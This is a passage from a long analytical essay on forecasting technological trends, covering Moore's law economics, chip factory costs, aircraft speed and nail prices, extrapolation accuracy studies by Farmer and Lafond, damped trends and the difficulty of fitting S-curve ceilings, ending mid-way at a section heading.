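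*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Teresa Fort and colleagues, uses the patents of all US firms over 45 years. It finds that patents per unit of research have risen, and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady. The rise could partly reflect firms patenting smaller ideas, though the steady link to productivity growth makes this less likely. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes slower growth to markets in which innovative firms now struggle to win customers from their rivals. If that is right, hiring more researchers would do little to restore growth across the economy.

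None of this changes the finding about chips much. A recalculation on the blog Nintil, using consumer prices instead of wages, gave the same answer. Optimists can accept the finding and reply that research effort will keep growing. Semiconductor companies spend very roughly $100 billion a year on research, about 0.1% of world output. To add 7% more researchers a year at rising wages, they would have to raise spending by perhaps 9% a year after inflation. If the world economy grew by 3% a year, the share would reach about 0.3% in twenty years, which is affordable if customers want the chips. Finding the people could be harder. *Something Is Getting Harder to Find But It's Not Ideas*, a post on the Progress Forum, notes that on Bloom and colleagues' account, growth cannot continue at its current rate if the population of researchers ages and shrinks.

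### The rising price of a chip factory

Chip factories, like research, have become more expensive. Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* lists typical prices of about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010, doubling about every seven years before adjusting for inflation. In 2016 The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* reported a price of about $7 billion for a leading factory and a forecast of more than $16 billion for one that could make 5 nm chips. The forecast price was nearly a third of Intel's annual revenue, which had grown by only 2% in four years. The analyst Linley Gwennap told the magazine that Moore's law was over "from an economic standpoint".

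The price of a chip factory matters less than the price of what it makes, as the journalist Philip Ross pointed out in 2003 in a passage Gwern quotes. A $100 billion factory would be a good investment if it could undercut a $10 billion one. Ross also described the failure of Rock's law, which holds that the cost of chipmaking tools doubles every four years and implied that a factory would cost $10 billion by 2003. Factories that year cost about $2 billion, no more than in the late 1990s, and handled at least twice as many wafers an hour as in the early 1990s.

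The factory cost per transistor, like the silicon cost, falls only if output grows faster than cost. If a factory's output and the price of building it both double every four years, the factory cost per transistor stops falling.

The money for 5 nm factories came from TSMC's customers rather than from Intel. TSMC's annual revenue rose from about $27 billion in 2015 to more than $120 billion in 2025, first because of phones and then because of AI. The company began mass production of 5 nm chips in 2020, and in 2025 it said its planned Arizona site, with six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, would cost $165 billion. Anyone who had looked only at Intel's accounts in 2016 would have missed these customers. The industry now depends on them continuing to buy.

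### Improvements that nobody will pay for

The speed record for aircraft rose almost exponentially for half a century, doubling about every 13 years. It was 204 km/h in 1913, 709 km/h in 1934, 1,822 km/h in 1956 and 3,332 km/h in 1965. In 1976 an SR-71 spy plane reached 3,530 km/h, and no jet aircraft has officially beaten that in the fifty years since.

Today's airliners are no faster than the Boeing 707 of 1958, which cruised at around 900 km/h. Engineers knew how to build faster aircraft. The X-15, an experimental American rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. But air resistance rises roughly with the square of speed, so flying twice as fast at a given altitude takes about four times as much energy per kilometre. Airlines put only 14 supersonic Concordes into service and retired them in 2003. Satellites took over much of the work of spy planes.

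Regulation was another reason, besides passengers' unwillingness to pay. Supersonic aircraft produce a loud boom, and in 1973 the US government banned civil supersonic flight over land, which closed many of the most profitable routes. But Concorde also struggled on Atlantic routes, where it was allowed to fly at full speed.

A craft goes into orbit at about 28,000 km/h, so in 1976 speed in the atmosphere had roughly three doublings left. A forecaster who looked only for a physical limit would have expected the trend to continue at the old rate until about 2015, but it had already ended.

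Aviation did improve in other ways. Inflation-adjusted fares fell, and airliners became safer and far more economical. This is a good defence of the claim that technology as a whole keeps improving, but it does not support forecasts that aircraft would keep getting faster.

The price of nails followed a trend for longer. Sichel (2021), in *The Price of Nails since 1695*, estimates that nails became about ten times cheaper relative to other consumer goods between the late eighteenth century and the middle of the twentieth. The price fell by an average of 1.6% a year from 1792 to 1930. Blacksmiths first forged nails by hand, then machines cut them from strips of iron, and from the 1880s machines made them from steel wire. A skilled blacksmith needed about a minute to make one nail, while a worker today, looking after several machines, makes about 3,500 in that time.

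Nail prices fell much less than labour because nails are made of metal. Materials were about 36% of the cost in 1790, so even if everything else had become free, the price would have fallen by less than a factor of three. The rest of the fall required cheaper metal or less of it in each nail, and manufacturers got both. Wire nails are much thinner, so a pound contains about 150 of them instead of 85.

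The measured real price of nails has risen since the 1930s. Sichel attributes this partly to more expensive materials and partly to a fall in measured productivity, which he finds puzzling. He suspects the figures no longer cover the same product. By the 1980s imports had taken about 70% of the US market, and American manufacturers had turned to specialized, more expensive nails. The real price of imported nails, screws and similar hardware fell by nearly 60% between 1974 and 2018, so an ordinary nail may not have become more expensive.

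Sichel's figures suggest why few people had a reason to restart the trend, though he does not say that demand ended it. In the 1700s people sometimes burned down abandoned buildings to recover the nails. Nails made up 0.4% of US output in 1810, a slightly larger share than household purchases of personal computers and related equipment in 2019. A tenfold fall in their price would then have saved about 0.36% of national output. By 2017 nails were less than 0.01% of output, so the same fall would have saved almost nothing.

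By the early 1980s, when nail guns became widely available, it made more sense to save the labour of using nails than to make nails cheaper. Sichel estimates that driving a nail with a hammer costs 7.7 cents in total, of which the nail is less than one cent, so even free nails would cut the cost by only about 10%. A nail gun cuts it to 3.6 cents, although nails packed for the gun cost twice as much. These estimates assume six nails a minute with a hammer and 20 with a gun, speeds Sichel got from trying both himself.

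When the price of computing has fallen, customers have usually bought so much more of it that total spending has risen, and the extra revenue has paid for the next generation of chips. Nails, by contrast, became ten times cheaper while their share of the economy fell more than fortyfold. Optimists about chips therefore have a better answer to the problem of demand than a nail manufacturer would have had in 1930, but only while customers still respond to lower prices in this way. If that changes, it could appear in revenue before it appears in performance.

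### Dependence on a few suppliers

Gwern argues that the chip industry is unusually vulnerable because so much of its production is concentrated in a few factories. He cites a 2012 count in which 20 manufacturers could make 130 nm chips but only five could make 22 or 20 nm chips. Today three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, make the most advanced processors, and TSMC makes most of them, largely in Taiwan. All three buy their extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML, which gets the mirrors from one German company, Zeiss.

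New transistor shapes, stacked transistors and chiplets are different engineering routes, but at the leading edge they need the same factories and the same printing machines. A war over Taiwan could delay all of them, and having more transistor designs would not reduce that risk.

The long record of Moore's law provides little evidence about this danger. Gwern observes that the record comes from a favourable period, in which the main chipmaking countries fought no major war on their own territory, and governments subsidized the industry heavily and never tried to stop it. He does not think terrorists could do much lasting damage to chip production, but he thinks states could. If states ended research, costs at existing factories would fall a little further and then level off. If they destroyed the factories, the knowledge would survive, but manufacturers could not use it to make cheap chips.

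The one partial test of losing a sole supplier has been in China, where the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines since 2019. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC still made 7 nm chips by splitting patterns over several exposures on older machines, apparently with more defects and at higher cost. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced working chips. Losing the supplier has delayed China by years without stopping it, but China could spend enormous sums on a replacement and learn from a machine that already existed elsewhere.

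Shortages are a milder form of the same problem. SK Hynix, one of the three large manufacturers of memory chips, said in October 2025 that customers had already bought its entire output for 2026. Electricity has also become scarce in some places. In PJM, a grid region that covers all or part of 13 US states, the price that power plants receive for promising to be available rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27. Demand from data centres was a major cause. Both shortages affect every kind of AI chip.

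These shortages are likely to be temporary because high prices encourage companies to build more memory factories and power plants. But building them takes years, so a shortage can push a measure such as calculations per dollar below its trend for part of a twenty-year forecast, even if it never affects what chips can do.

### Rules that raise the cost of every design

US nuclear reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them, the opposite of what Wright's law predicts. Reactors that utilities completed in the late 1980s cost several times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those completed in the early 1970s. More recently, a Georgia utility and its partners expected two new reactors at the Vogtle plant to cost about $14 billion. They finished the second in 2024, about seven years late, and the two together cost more than $30 billion.

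Regulation raised costs partly because the rules changed during construction. Builders had to redo work that had met the earlier rules, and the delays added interest. If a company borrows evenly over a five-year project at 7%, interest adds about 20% to the cost. Over twelve years it adds 57%. Engineers had other reactor designs, including some cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal, but any of them would have needed approval from the same regulator, whose rules were written for water-cooled reactors. Reviewing an unfamiliar design would probably have been slower and more expensive.

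Researchers disagree about how much of the increase came from regulation. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the cost of a US reactor's containment building had more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of this. Workers had also become less productive on site. US electricity use also grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis than utilities had expected, and they cancelled more than 100 reactors.

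Optimists can point out that rules differ between countries and can change. South Korea's nuclear construction costs fell over several decades as it built a series of similar reactors. One country's regulation can therefore affect every design within its borders without affecting the technology worldwide. National rules can do wider damage in chipmaking, because so many countries depend on the same few suppliers. A Dutch export rule, for example, closed a route for every chipmaker in China.

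### How much growth the galaxy could hold

Some limits are so general that no route could avoid them, but so distant that they hardly affect a forecast. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, calculates that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰, times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

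One objection is that growth need not use more material, because people could keep inventing better ways to use the same atoms, as they do when they write better software. Karnofsky addressed this in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. The number of atoms is indeed not a strict limit on economic value. In a forum discussion of the essay, Karnofsky accepted that his conclusion rests on an intuitive judgment about how much value an atom could support, and said he would like better estimates.

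The conclusion barely depends on the exact limit. If the true limit were a trillion times lower, growth at 2% would still take 6,800 years to reach it, only about 1,400 years less. For the same reason, the calculation is nearly useless for forecasting the next few decades. Twenty years of growth at 2% makes the economy about 1.5 times as large, while the limit would allow it to become 10⁷⁰ times as large.

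Karnofsky thinks growth could speed up first, and he does not use this limit to predict a slowdown soon. He notes that an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit in about 250 years. A quantity that doubled every two years, like the number of transistors on a chip, would grow by a factor of 3 × 10⁷⁰ in about 470 years.

Whether a limit matters to a forecast depends on how many doublings remain before it and how many the forecast requires. At 2% growth, Karnofsky's limit is about 234 doublings away, and a twenty-year forecast requires about half a doubling. In Ho and colleagues' central estimate, 7.7 doublings of energy efficiency remained in 2023, and twenty years at the recent pace would require 7.4.

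## How accurately extrapolation has forecast technology

Forecasters can also extend a trend without considering its causes. Researchers have tested this method against past costs of several dozen technologies. It did fairly well up to about ten years ahead, and it beat expert forecasts for energy technologies. But its errors grow quickly as forecasts reach further ahead, and few data series are long enough to test a twenty-year forecast.

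In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested extrapolation on the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer. For each technology, they used six consecutive years of costs to forecast the cost in every later year in the data, up to twenty years ahead. They then moved the six-year window forward a year and repeated the process, which gave them 6,391 forecasts across all the technologies. This method, called hindcasting, is a harder test than fitting a line to the whole series because each forecast uses only data from before the year it predicts.

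### How large an error to expect

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of cost, then each year

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shock, n_t, is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, the technology's yearly volatility. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a silicon shortage makes solar panels 15% more expensive this year, the forecast starts from the higher price. A forecast based on a straight line fitted to the data would instead have the price return to the line.

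To forecast τ years ahead, a forecaster takes the latest value of y and adds τ times the estimated drift, μ̂, which is the average of the last m yearly changes. The error is then

τ × (μ − μ̂) + (n_(t+1) + … + n_(t+τ)).

The second part is the sum of the shocks still to come. Each has variance K², and they are independent, so together they have variance τK². The first part is there because past shocks have distorted the estimate of the drift. An average of m independent changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are also independent of each other, so the two variances add up to

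K² × (τ + τ²/m).

Suppose K is 0.15, the forecaster has 15 yearly changes, and the forecast is for twenty years ahead. The bracket is 20 + 400/15, or 46.7, and the variance is 1.05. The standard deviation is 1.02 on the logarithmic scale, so the actual cost has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.8 of the forecast. With a drift of −0.10, or a fall of roughly 10% a year, the central forecast is for the technology to become 7.4 times cheaper, and the range runs from 2.7 to 21 times.

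More than half of that variance comes from uncertainty about the drift, even with 15 years of data. For a forecast five years ahead, this uncertainty accounts for only a quarter of the variance, and the range is 1.5-fold either way. Its share grows with longer forecasts because an error in the estimated drift adds up every year.

### How the forecasts turned out

The formula correctly described how errors grew with time, but the actual squared errors were about twice as large as it implied. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so shocks cancel out less than they would if they were independent. They adjusted the model to let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. This multiplies the variance of a long-range forecast by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). They set θ at 0.63,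 which nearly doubles the variance and widens the range in the example from 2.8-fold to 4-fold.

They chose θ = 0.63 because it made the model match the observed errors. Their direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25. The good match is therefore partly a result of how they chose θ, although a single value had to fit the errors at twenty different horizons.

The higher value may also be making up for abrupt changes in the rate of progress, which occur in some of the series. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, but they left them in the data, so their tests included forecasts made before a break about years after it. Their error ranges therefore allow for breaks as large and as frequent as those in their data. They concluded that such breaks are not frequent or large enough to make forecasting useless.

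Farmer and Lafond found no clear tendency for forecasts up to 11 years ahead to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Beyond that, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast, but the evidence for these longer forecasts is thin. Judging by the lengths of the series, 26 of the 53 technologies allow at least one ten-year forecast, but only nine allow a twenty-year forecast. Those nine yield 121 twenty-year forecasts, 54 of them about American milk. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight did not change their main results, but equal weighting cannot make up for having so few technologies.

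Even a forecaster who relies entirely on this method should take a slowdown seriously. With the wider error range, the technology in the example has about a 7% chance of costing more in twenty years than it does today. It has almost a one-in-four chance of improving less than half as fast as before, and the same chance of improving more than one and a half times as fast as before.

The uncertainty is larger for computing, because technologies that improved faster also had more volatile costs. The cost of DRAM chips fell by about 36% a year, with a K of 0.38. Using 0.38 instead of 0.15 in the example gives a range of 13-fold either way, even before the correction for autocorrelation. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a shorter test on processors, in which researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts up to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the counts fell within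 the predicted range, but transistor counts usually double only twice in four years.

Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar panel prices. Panels cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, after getting about 10% cheaper every year since 1980. They expected this trend to continue, with a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their central forecast works out at about 45 cents for 2019, when the price was 38 cents according to Our World in Data. For 2024 it works out at 27 cents, but by then Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for around 10 cents, many of them at a loss. That price is still inside the forecast's 95% range.

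### Forecasting from time or from production

Nagy and colleagues compared Moore's law, Wright's law and four other formulas by hindcasting with their 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate, though the gap widened at longer horizons. A formula that combined time and production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining formulas.

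In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues repeated the comparison with 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law an advantage by basing its forecasts on actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know. Its forecasts were still only slightly more accurate than those from Moore's law, and the two methods' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

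This is because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for most of the technologies, which makes the two laws nearly equivalent. Annual production fluctuates, but Wright's law uses the running total, which is much smoother. Lafond and colleagues show that the variance of growth in the total is approximately the variance of growth in annual production times tanh(g/2), where g is the average growth rate. If annual production grows by 10% a year, give or take 10 percentage points, growth in the total varies by only about 2 percentage points.

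These tests therefore provide little evidence about what happens to costs when sales stall. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database lacks the cases needed to study this, in which production did not grow exponentially. This gap is serious for anyone forecasting a slowdown, because a loss of demand can stop every route at once.

A forecast from Wright's law also requires a forecast of production. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. This assumes that the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average from 2010 to 2025. The paper starts from 2010 because a statistical test found faster progress since then. Starting there is reasonable if the faster progress lasts, but Farmer and Lafond's forecasts became more accurate as they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes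 they tried in their main test. Discarding the years before a supposed break therefore loses some of that accuracy.

The forecaster must also decide whose production counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines machines that make hydrogen by splitting water. Even at the same assumed learning rate, its projections changed substantially with assumptions about how far experience with one design or in one region lowers costs for others.

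### Extrapolation against experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested extrapolation against expert forecasts for six energy technologies. The experts had given ranges of possible costs in formal surveys. The researchers generated forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws, using only the data available in various past years, and checked both sets of forecasts against actual costs in 2019.

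The ranges from the two laws contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The laws' middle forecasts were also closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. But both kinds of forecast were usually too pessimistic, as costs fell further than the middle forecasts in five of the six cases.

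The researchers warn against generalizing from these results, because they cover few technologies and at most ten years. The technologies were also not independent. The researchers think policies and market changes across the energy sector probably explain why costs fell faster than past data implied. A shared cause can speed up or stop several technologies at once, so the six cases provide less evidence than six unrelated technologies would.

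Overconfidence among experts is common in other fields too. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that, in reviews of past forecasts, actual outcomes too often fell outside the experts' ranges. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggested a social reason to Quartz, saying that experts risk ridicule if they forecast that something will get 80% cheaper in ten years, although solar power had done so. He added that prices might still hit a floor, and solar prices did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, became expensive.

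Computer models of the energy system also underestimated how fast costs would fall. On average, they projected that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, but costs actually fell by about 15% a year, according to the research library Altiorem's summary of work by Way, Ives and colleagues (2021). Over ten years, a 2.6% annual decline reduces costs by 23%, while a 15% decline reduces them by 80%. Many of the models also set a minimum possible cost, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

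The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, repeatedly underestimated how fast solar power would spread. For years its annual outlooks showed new installations levelling off, while actual installations kept growing. In one of the agency's more optimistic scenarios, solar panels would generate 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond compared this with a simple extension of the trend, in which solar power would supply 20% of all energy by 2027.

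Both forecasts now look wrong. Solar panels generated about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, roughly double their share in 2021, so they will probably pass 16% long before 2050. But electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar will not supply 20% of all energy by 2027. Farmer and Lafond gave the 2027 extrapolation without an error range, and noted that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

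The IEA's scenarios also depend on assumed policies, so some of their errors may reflect policies that differed from those assumed rather than poor forecasting. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* points out that many energy projections describe the best way to reach a goal under given conditions. But governments and companies use such scenarios as forecasts, and neither point easily excuses a long series of errors in the same direction.

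Expert knowledge is still useful. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts assess how complex a design is and how much it has to be customized for each site. Researchers then estimate the learning rate from older technologies with similar features. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrating solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the projected ranges largely overlapped with actual costs. Experts seem to judge a technology's design better than its future price. The method is also useful for new technologies, which have no trend to extend.

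Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes a review of futurists' predictions by the programmer Dan Luu. Luu found that people who relied on a few big ideas, such as the supreme importance of Moore's law, generally forecast badly, whether or not the ideas were right. The more accurate forecasters knew their subject deeply and tended to learn from their past errors.

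### Should forecasters assume that a trend will fade?

Business forecasters often assume that a trend will weaken. They multiply the expected change by a factor φ, slightly below 1, for each further year. As *Long Short-term Memory RNN* (2021) explains, a forecast h years ahead then includes

φ + φ² + … + φ^h

years' worth of the trend instead of h years' worth. If φ is 0.9, a twenty-year forecast includes only 7.9 years' worth of progress, and no forecast, however long, ever includes more than nine.

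This method, the damped trend, has a good record. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) calls it very robust and hard to outperform. Much of the evidence for such simple methods comes from the M competitions, in which researchers test forecasting methods on large collections of data. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) recounts that methods from the same family beat several more complex ones in the third competition.

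It is doubtful how far this applies to technology. According to *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026), the series in the first and third competitions came from business, industry, finance, economics and population statistics. The yearly series required forecasts only six years ahead. With φ at 0.9, a six-year forecast loses only 1.8 years' worth of the trend, while a twenty-year forecast loses 12.

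Damping would have made a forecast of transistor counts much worse and a forecast of clock speed much better. Transistor counts doubled about every two years for half a century, a rate that gives about 1,000-fold growth in twenty years. A damped forecast with φ at 0.9 would have given about 15-fold growth, which is 65 times too low. Clock speed doubled every 2.3 years until the late 1990s. Extending that rate for twenty years from the mid-2000s gives about 400-fold growth, and damping it gives 11-fold. Clock speed actually rose by about 60%, so even the damped forecast would have been about seven times too high.

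Farmer and Lafond did not test damping, but their results suggest that forecasters should use it sparingly. Their undamped forecasts were not clearly too optimistic at ten years, as they would have been if cost trends usually faded within that time. Damping would have made the forecasts in Meng and colleagues' comparison worse, since they were already too pessimistic. Farmer and Lafond did find that forecasts beyond 11 years were slightly too optimistic, which favours a little damping at longer ranges. For example, with φ at 0.98, a twenty-year forecast includes about 16 years' worth of progress, though there are too few long series to estimate φ precisely.

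### Which technologies end up in the data

Farmer and Lafond's test probably also makes damping look less useful than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. They judged this from each complete series, including the years they then forecast, so a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would qualify. The rule tends to exclude technologies that improved for a few years and then stopped, where undamped forecasts do worst.

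The original 66 were also a biased sample, because products that left the market early have no long price record. Lafond and colleagues took most of their series from earlier studies of learning curves and warn that their data probably have "a strong sample bias".

How much these omissions matter depends on the forecast. For a technology that has improved steadily for thirty years, such as the transistor, leaving out products that failed early does little harm, but leaving out products that improved for that long and then stalled would do much more. Long series that continue past the end of a trend, like those for nails and aircraft speed, are therefore especially valuable, but these databases contain few of them.

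The 53 technologies also amount to fewer than 53 independent cases. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of them as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium. Many of these series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so they stop just before the 1973 oil crisis. The crisis made oil and gas much more expensive, and these are the raw materials for many of the products, including polyethylene and styrene. If the series had continued for a few more years, this one event would have disrupted many of the trends together. The hindcasts therefore probably understate the risk that a shared cause will make many forecasts fail at once.

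### When to trust the curve over the explanation

Some advocates of extrapolation argue that a trend can be better evidence about the future than any explanation of it. The causes people can name, they say, are usually only part of what drives progress, and broader forces lie behind them, such as the rewards for getting around each obstacle. People also struggle to imagine routes that nobody has discovered yet. Forecasts based on known causes and their limits therefore tend to exaggerate the obstacles. These advocates claim only that the simple continuation of the curve deserves some weight, not that growth will be exactly exponential.

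Sceptics reply that almost anyone would give the curve some weight, and that the disagreement is about how much. They ask which kinds of trends extrapolation has worked for, and how well. Their counterexample is Spain's economy, which grew by more than 3% a year in the decade before the financial crisis but by about 1% a year in the decade after 2009. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have greatly overestimated later growth.

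The tests partly answer the sceptics. Extrapolation has forecast unit costs reasonably well over periods of up to about ten years for products whose output kept growing. The record of solar power, one of these products, supports the advocates' explanation, because manufacturers found ways to go below the cost floors that modellers had set. The tests do not show similar success for national income, technologies whose sales have stopped growing, or most twenty-year forecasts.

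The Spanish case also shows that an explanation should count against the curve when it identifies something that would hold back the whole measure. Growth before the crisis had depended heavily on a boom in credit and construction, so an observer who knew this had a specific reason to doubt the trend. Agarwal and colleagues had the same kind of reason in 2000 when they predicted smaller gains in clock speed.

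Forecasters can combine the two approaches. *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022) reports that in both the first and third M competitions, combining several methods was more accurate, on average, than using the individual methods alone. The evidence favours forecasting the cost of an established technology over the next five to ten years by starting from the extrapolated range and changing it only for a specific reason.

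The size of that change is harder to estimate. Hindcasts average over every year in the data, including many in which nobody expected trouble, so they do not show how well extrapolation performs once engineers have identified an obstacle that affects every route. Researchers would need dated warnings, each classified by whether it concerned one route or all of them, and a record of what happened after each, but none of these studies includes such a dataset.

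## Estimating when a trend will end

Every exponential trend ends eventually, so a twenty-year forecast depends on whether the trend will end within that time. Some forecasters fit an S-curve to the data and read off its ceiling. Others estimate when the trend will end from its age alone. Fitted ceilings are unreliable until growth has started to slow, and estimates from age have very wide ranges, so if engineers know of a specific limit, it is usually better evidence.

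### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

On a logistic curve, growth slows as the quantity y approaches the ceiling L:

y′ = k × (1 − y/L) × y.

While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost 1 and y grows exponentially at rate k. If t₀ is the time of the inflection point and u = k(t − t₀), the solution is y = L·e^u / (1 + e^u). In the distant past this is almost the same as the exponential E = L·e^u. Dividing one by the other gives

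y/E = 1/(1 + e^u) = 1 − y/L.

The logistic curve lies below its matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. The gap is 1% at 1% of the ceiling, 10% at 10%, and 50% at the inflection point.

The matching exponential, e^u, is 1/9 when the logistic curve is at 10% of its ceiling and 1 at the inflection point. It grows ninefold in between, which takes 3.2 doublings. If it doubles every two years, a forecaster who notices as soon as the curve falls 10% below the exponential has just over six years' warning of the inflection point.

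The gap between a slowing trend and the matching exponential is hard to notice because nobody knows that exponential. The forecaster has to estimate its growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower rate accounts for most of the gap. Suppose there are ten error-free yearly measurements, the last of them at 10% of the ceiling. The best straight line through them on a logarithmic scale is within 2.5% of every point, and its doubling time is 2.06 years instead of 2.

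Real data also contain noise. The blog post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that if the errors are independent, enough data will separate the two curves. But correlated errors, which the post mentions only in passing, are probably normal for technology. In Farmer and Lafond's model of costs, for example, each shock is permanent and shifts all later values.

If shocks are permanent, the forecaster has to look for a change in the growth rate itself. When the curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by a tenth, from 0.347 to 0.312 a year in natural logarithms. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.15, it would take about 75 years of data at the new rate for the drop to be twice its standard error, but the curve reaches its inflection point in six years.

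The post's main argument is that three perfect measurements determine a logistic curve, but a real trend may follow a different S-curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) replaces the bracket in the equation with a general damping term, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. If this term stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, growth is perfectly exponential up to that point. Even infinitely many perfect measurements would then be consistent with any ceiling more than twice as high as the latest measurement.

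Some technologies probably behave roughly like this. Early buyers of a new product may differ so much from later ones that we can't estimate the size of the eventual market from their purchases. Heat did little to slow the rise in clock speeds while engineers could still lower the voltage, so speed measurements from those years showed hardly any sign of the limit, although engineers could find it in the physics of the transistor.

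### How uncertain fitted ceilings are

Estimates of an S-curve's ceiling become useful once the data reach roughly the inflection point. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 curves to simulated data. When the data covered at least half of the S-curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the uncertainty in the ceiling was below 20% with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, reports the same result with 95% confidence.

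Data that cover half the curve already reach the inflection point, so this result doesn't help predict when the slowdown will begin. The simulated data also appear to come from logistic curves. If so, the 20% accounts for measurement error but not for the possibility that the real trend isn't logistic.

Modis, who had been fitting S-curves for 22 years, warns that every fitting program tends to put the ceiling too low. He compensates by fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

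The choice of which data to fit can matter even more. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and the two gave very different forecasts. He preferred the second and thought Microsoft might have filled half its niche, which would put its revenue near its peak in 2007. Its annual revenue has since more than tripled after inflation. Modis had allowed for a major change in the company, and the move into cloud computing may count as one. But companies often keep growing by adding new lines of business, so a forecast that excludes them is little use for predicting a company's future.

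Sandberg and colleagues explain that, before the inflection point, this bias tends to put the fitted ceiling at about twice the current level and the fitted inflection point close to the present. Someone who refits the curve every year may therefore announce every year that the slowdown is beginning. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating the fitted ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping is already strong at low levels.

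The estimates look much better in one of their own tests, but the method's starting assumption was centered on the right answer. It treated all ceilings between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the true ceiling was 1. They drew five noisy points from a logistic curve, the last when the curve was at 27% of its ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate.

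Epidemics are a good real-world test because health authorities publish frequent counts and the size of the population limits the total. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fitted logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases from March 2020. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, accounting for more than 99% of the variation in the data. Yet the forecasts were highly sensitive to the last data point, so a close fit to past cases was no evidence that the predicted ceiling was right.

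*Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* (Lee, Lei and Mallick, 2020) estimated that the United States would have about 1.76 million cases in total. The country eventually reported more than 100 million. Later waves and new variants caused much of the difference, and data from the first wave could not have revealed them.

Oil production shows how a new route can make a forecast wrong after it was right at first. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. US production peaked in 1970, but world production kept rising. Hydraulic fracturing later opened up American deposits that had been too expensive to exploit, and by 2018 US production had passed its 1970 record.

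In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists more slowdowns that forecasters expected too soon. The United Nations, for example, kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. His other examples are the forecasts of solar installations described earlier and an S-curve fitted to AI data. Alexander picked these cases because they failed, so they do not show how often such forecasts are wrong. Forecasters also miss slowdowns that are close, as the chip industry's planners did when they expected clock speeds to reach 28.8 GHz.

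### Leaving the ending out

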